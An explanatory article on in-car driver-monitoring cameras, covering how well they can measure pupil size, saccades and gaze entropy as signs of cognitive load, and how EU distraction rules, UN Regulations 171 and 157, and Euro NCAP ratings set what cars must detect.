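The protocol also covers drivers whose eyelids are only 6 mm apart when they are awake and attentive. At night a wide pupil could be larger than that gap, so the lids would hide its top and bottom and the ellipse would depend on the sides alone. A long fringe, a hat or thick eyelash make-up can hide more of the eye, but in these cases the car only has to tell the driver that monitoring has stopped. The protocol lists seven behaviours, including eating, laughing and singing, but requires monitoring to keep working only while the driver is talking, which includes phone calls.

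Sunlight contains a lot of infrared, so it can overwhelm the lamps or throw a sharp shadow across one eye. Engineers can limit this by flashing the lamps brightly during very short exposures. Euro NCAP requires monitoring to work from 1 lux (roughly a dark road at night) to 100,000 lux (full sun), and the carmaker must submit evidence that it does. Independent checks are less demanding. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), laboratories avoid strong shadows and do not drive towards or away from direct sun, so most of the evidence on low sun comes from the carmaker. Test drivers do wear a randomly chosen accessory that obscures part of the face, and they note irrelevant warnings during a separate drive on public roads.

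On a rough road the driver's head shakes. If it moves at 5 cm a second during a 5-millisecond exposure, the eye travels a quarter of a millimetre, which blurs the edge of the pupil by half a pixel. Reflexes also turn the eyes to keep the view steady as the head shakes. In a driving simulator, Le and colleagues found that these reflex movements matched a model's predictions less well when drivers did an N-back task, so the mismatch might serve as a measure of load. This measure is attractive for real roads, but it would need more precise eye tracking than gaze direction does.

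### When the eyes leave the picture

In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment, the fixed eye tracker lost track of the Level 3 drivers' eyes while they played a game on a touchscreen beside the gear lever. This left no usable pupil data from the ten seconds before the takeover request, when a measure of driver load would be most useful.

A production car with one camera could have the same gap in its eye data when the driver looks at a screen. A second camera near the screen would reduce the gap, although the screen's brightness and closeness would also change pupil size. Level 2 drivers are supposed to watch the road, so if the camera loses sight of their eyes, that alone suggests they may be looking away.

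Software that ignores gaps in the gaze data could mistake a driver looking at a phone in her lap for one who is deep in thought. Suppose 60% of her fixations land on the road, 10% on each of two mirrors and 20% on the phone. Her stationary entropy is 1.57 bits. If the camera can't see her eyes whenever she looks at the phone, the remaining shares become 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%, and her measured entropy falls to 1.06 bits. Her gaze seems to have narrowed, as it does under cognitive load, when she has actually been looking away from the road. Counting "eyes not visible" as a separate region would avoid most of this error.

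The driver's hand can also block the camera's view. For cameras mounted in the instrument cluster, Euro NCAP's laboratories check that the car reports the problem when the driver grips the top of the steering wheel for at least ten seconds.

### Gaze entropy survives best

The limits of a production camera should affect stationary gaze entropy least. The pupil lies about 10 mm in front of the eye's centre of rotation, so a 1-degree rotation moves it by 0.17 mm, or a third of a pixel. If the software locates the centre of the pupil to within a tenth of a pixel, its random error in gaze direction is about 0.3 degrees. Glasses and poor calibration can add errors of several degrees, but a constant error shifts all fixations by the same amount and barely affects their spread.

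Larger random errors make every driver's gaze look more spread out, which hides part of the effect of load. At Leeds, the standard deviation of vertical gaze was about 3.4 degrees without the 2-back task and 2.4 degrees with it, a fall of 29%. With an added random error of 2 degrees, the measured values would be 3.9 and 3.1 degrees, a fall of 21%. Transition entropy is more sensitive to errors, because assigning one fixation to the wrong region can create two false transitions, one into the region and one out of it.

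Average pupil diameter is the second easiest of these signals to measure. The Leeds researchers detected a difference of 0.285 mm with a driver-facing infrared camera, so the measurement is possible if software can average over two minutes in steady light. On a real road, changes in light would probably be a bigger problem than the camera's resolution.

Saccade speed is the hardest of the three signals for the camera to measure. At 60 images a second, the camera takes only about two images during a small saccade. Random errors of 0.3 degrees in each of two successive images would also change the calculated speed by about 25 degrees a second, which is several times the reported effects of load.

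A study by Fridman and colleagues on real roads fits this ranking. They filmed drivers doing N-back tasks and trained software to sort six-second clips into low, medium and high load. Each clip had 90 frames, or 15 a second, which is far too slow to measure saccade speed. One of their methods followed the position of the pupil and the other used images of the eye region. Both relied on gaze becoming more concentrated under load, especially vertically. But sorting clips by load doesn't test how accurately the camera measures pupil diameter.

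Production systems can still make large errors in gaze direction. Ford's, for example, classified a look at a phone as a look at the windscreen. Suppliers have an interest in solving such problems, and some take part in the research. Lenné, one of Radhakrishnan's co-authors, worked for Seeing Machines, which made the tracker. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe pupil diameter as sensitive to subtle changes in workload, but say further research is needed on whether eye measures could work as real-time indicators in real driving.

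### What the rules ask cars to detect

The table summarises four sets of requirements. Three are legal rules, and Euro NCAP's is a voluntary rating.

| Requirement | What the car has to detect | Main time limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU distraction warning | Gaze directed low in the cabin, such as at the lap or gear lever | 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, 6 seconds from 20 km/h |
| UN Regulation 171 (Level 2), original text | Hands off the wheel, or gaze away from areas relevant to driving | 5 seconds for either, with up to 5 more for hands if the eyes are on the road |
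| UN Regulation 157 (Level 3) | At least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movement | Within the last 30 seconds |
| Euro NCAP rating | Looks away from the road, phone use, closed eyes, drowsiness and other impairment | 3 to 4 seconds for one long look, 10 seconds in any 30 for repeated glances |

None of these texts requires a measure of cognitive load, pupil diameter, saccade speed or gaze entropy.

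#### The EU's distraction warning

Distraction warnings have been required since 7 July 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023). Carmakers may add warnings based on cognitive distraction, but the *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023), which contain the technical details, neither define it nor set a test for it. The annexes mention saccades only as interruptions to ignore. If the driver's gaze leaves the low area and returns within 50 milliseconds, the timer must keep running.

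A European Commission background report explains the focus on visual distraction by citing research in which activities such as texting carried the highest odds of a crash. Visual distraction is also easier to test than cognitive load. Testers can ask a driver to stare at the glove box and measure how long the warning takes. They could impose cognitive load with an N-back task, but the same task may load some drivers more than others.

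The official test conditions are fairly easy for the camera. By default, test drivers wear no glasses, hat or mask and have no facial hair except eyebrows, although a carmaker may choose to include drivers with any of these. Their eyes may be up to 10 cm closer to the camera or farther from it than the design position. Over that range, each pixel of the example camera covers a width of 0.44 to 0.58 mm.

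The privacy rules could make it harder to use personal baselines. The system may use camera images but must not identify the driver, so it could not recognise her face and load her usual gaze entropy or pupil size. It is allowed up to a minute to calibrate at the start of a drive, which is too short to learn a reliable baseline for gaze entropy. A carmaker might be able to store a baseline in a profile that the driver selects, but the annexes don't address this.

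In March 2026 a UN forum adopted a regulation based on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. Both concern prolonged visual distraction.

#### UN rules for Level 2 and Level 3

A carmaker may design the EU warning to switch off automatically while Level 2 automation is running, provided the automation has suitable driver monitoring of its own. The original text of UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems and is published on EUR-Lex, makes eye gaze the minimum basis for judging whether a driver is visually disengaged. The car may use head direction if it can't determine gaze, or if head direction shows disengagement sooner. It must ask the driver to look back at the road after at most 5 seconds, intensify the request within 3 more seconds and, within another 5, tell the driver to take control.

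Under the regulation, a look back at the road must last at least 200 milliseconds to count. The driver in the San Antonio crash glanced forward for 200 to 400 milliseconds at a time, so those glances could have met the minimum. But the regulation also requires carmakers to deal with repeated short looks away. The woman on the phone to her brother would count as visually engaged throughout, because her eyes were on the road.

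UN members adopted a further series of amendments to Regulation 171 in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The proposal included better monitoring of driver disengagement and rules for periods when the car doesn't ask for hands on the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026). Norway's representative welcomed the monitoring changes but worried that the extra hands-off driving and the manoeuvres started by the car would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

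UN Regulation 157, which applies to Level 3, has been in force since 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). The amended text from UNECE, the UN commission responsible for these rules, requires the car to treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds. The car then gives a warning, and issues a takeover request if the warning has continued for 15 seconds. Blinking and deliberate head or body movements can both count as signs, so a driver absorbed in a film could pass by blinking and shifting in her seat. These signs help show that she is awake, but give little indication of how quickly she could make sense of the road.

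The June session also adopted a new UN regulation on automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a related proposal under which Regulation 157 would no longer apply to systems approved under the new regulation.

#### Euro NCAP's rating

Euro NCAP awards up to 25 points for driver monitoring: 15 for detecting distraction and phone use, and 10 for detecting impairment, sleep and unresponsiveness. It awards none for detecting cognitive load. To earn some of the phone points, a car must detect a phone held high on the steering wheel, just below the driver's view through the windscreen, which is close to the position where Ford's system failed.

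Two points are for detecting drowsiness and two for detecting other impairment, such as from alcohol or drugs. Carmakers can choose their own signals for these, and the car may take up to ten minutes to determine the driver's state. Production cars could therefore use pupil variability and the spread of gaze to detect drowsiness before they use them to estimate load.

To get full marks for distraction, the car must also respond to it by triggering its collision warning or automatic braking at least 200 milliseconds earlier. At 70 mph, the car covers about 6 metres in that time. The same response might suit an uncertain estimate of cognitive load, because a wrong estimate would interrupt the driver only if a collision already seemed likely.

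#### Hands off and mind off

fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), commissioned by the German carmakers' association, examined whether drivers pay less attention to the road when their hands are off the wheel. The study combined road tests around Munich with four simulator experiments, and compared hands-free systems that monitor the driver's gaze with systems that check for hands on the wheel. Visual attention to the road was similar or better with the hands-free systems, and drivers did not take longer to intervene.

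The study provides good evidence for monitoring gaze, but weaker evidence about whether drivers are mentally engaged, because it used visual attention as the indicator of engagement. By that measure, a driver who watches the road while thinking about something else is fully attentive.
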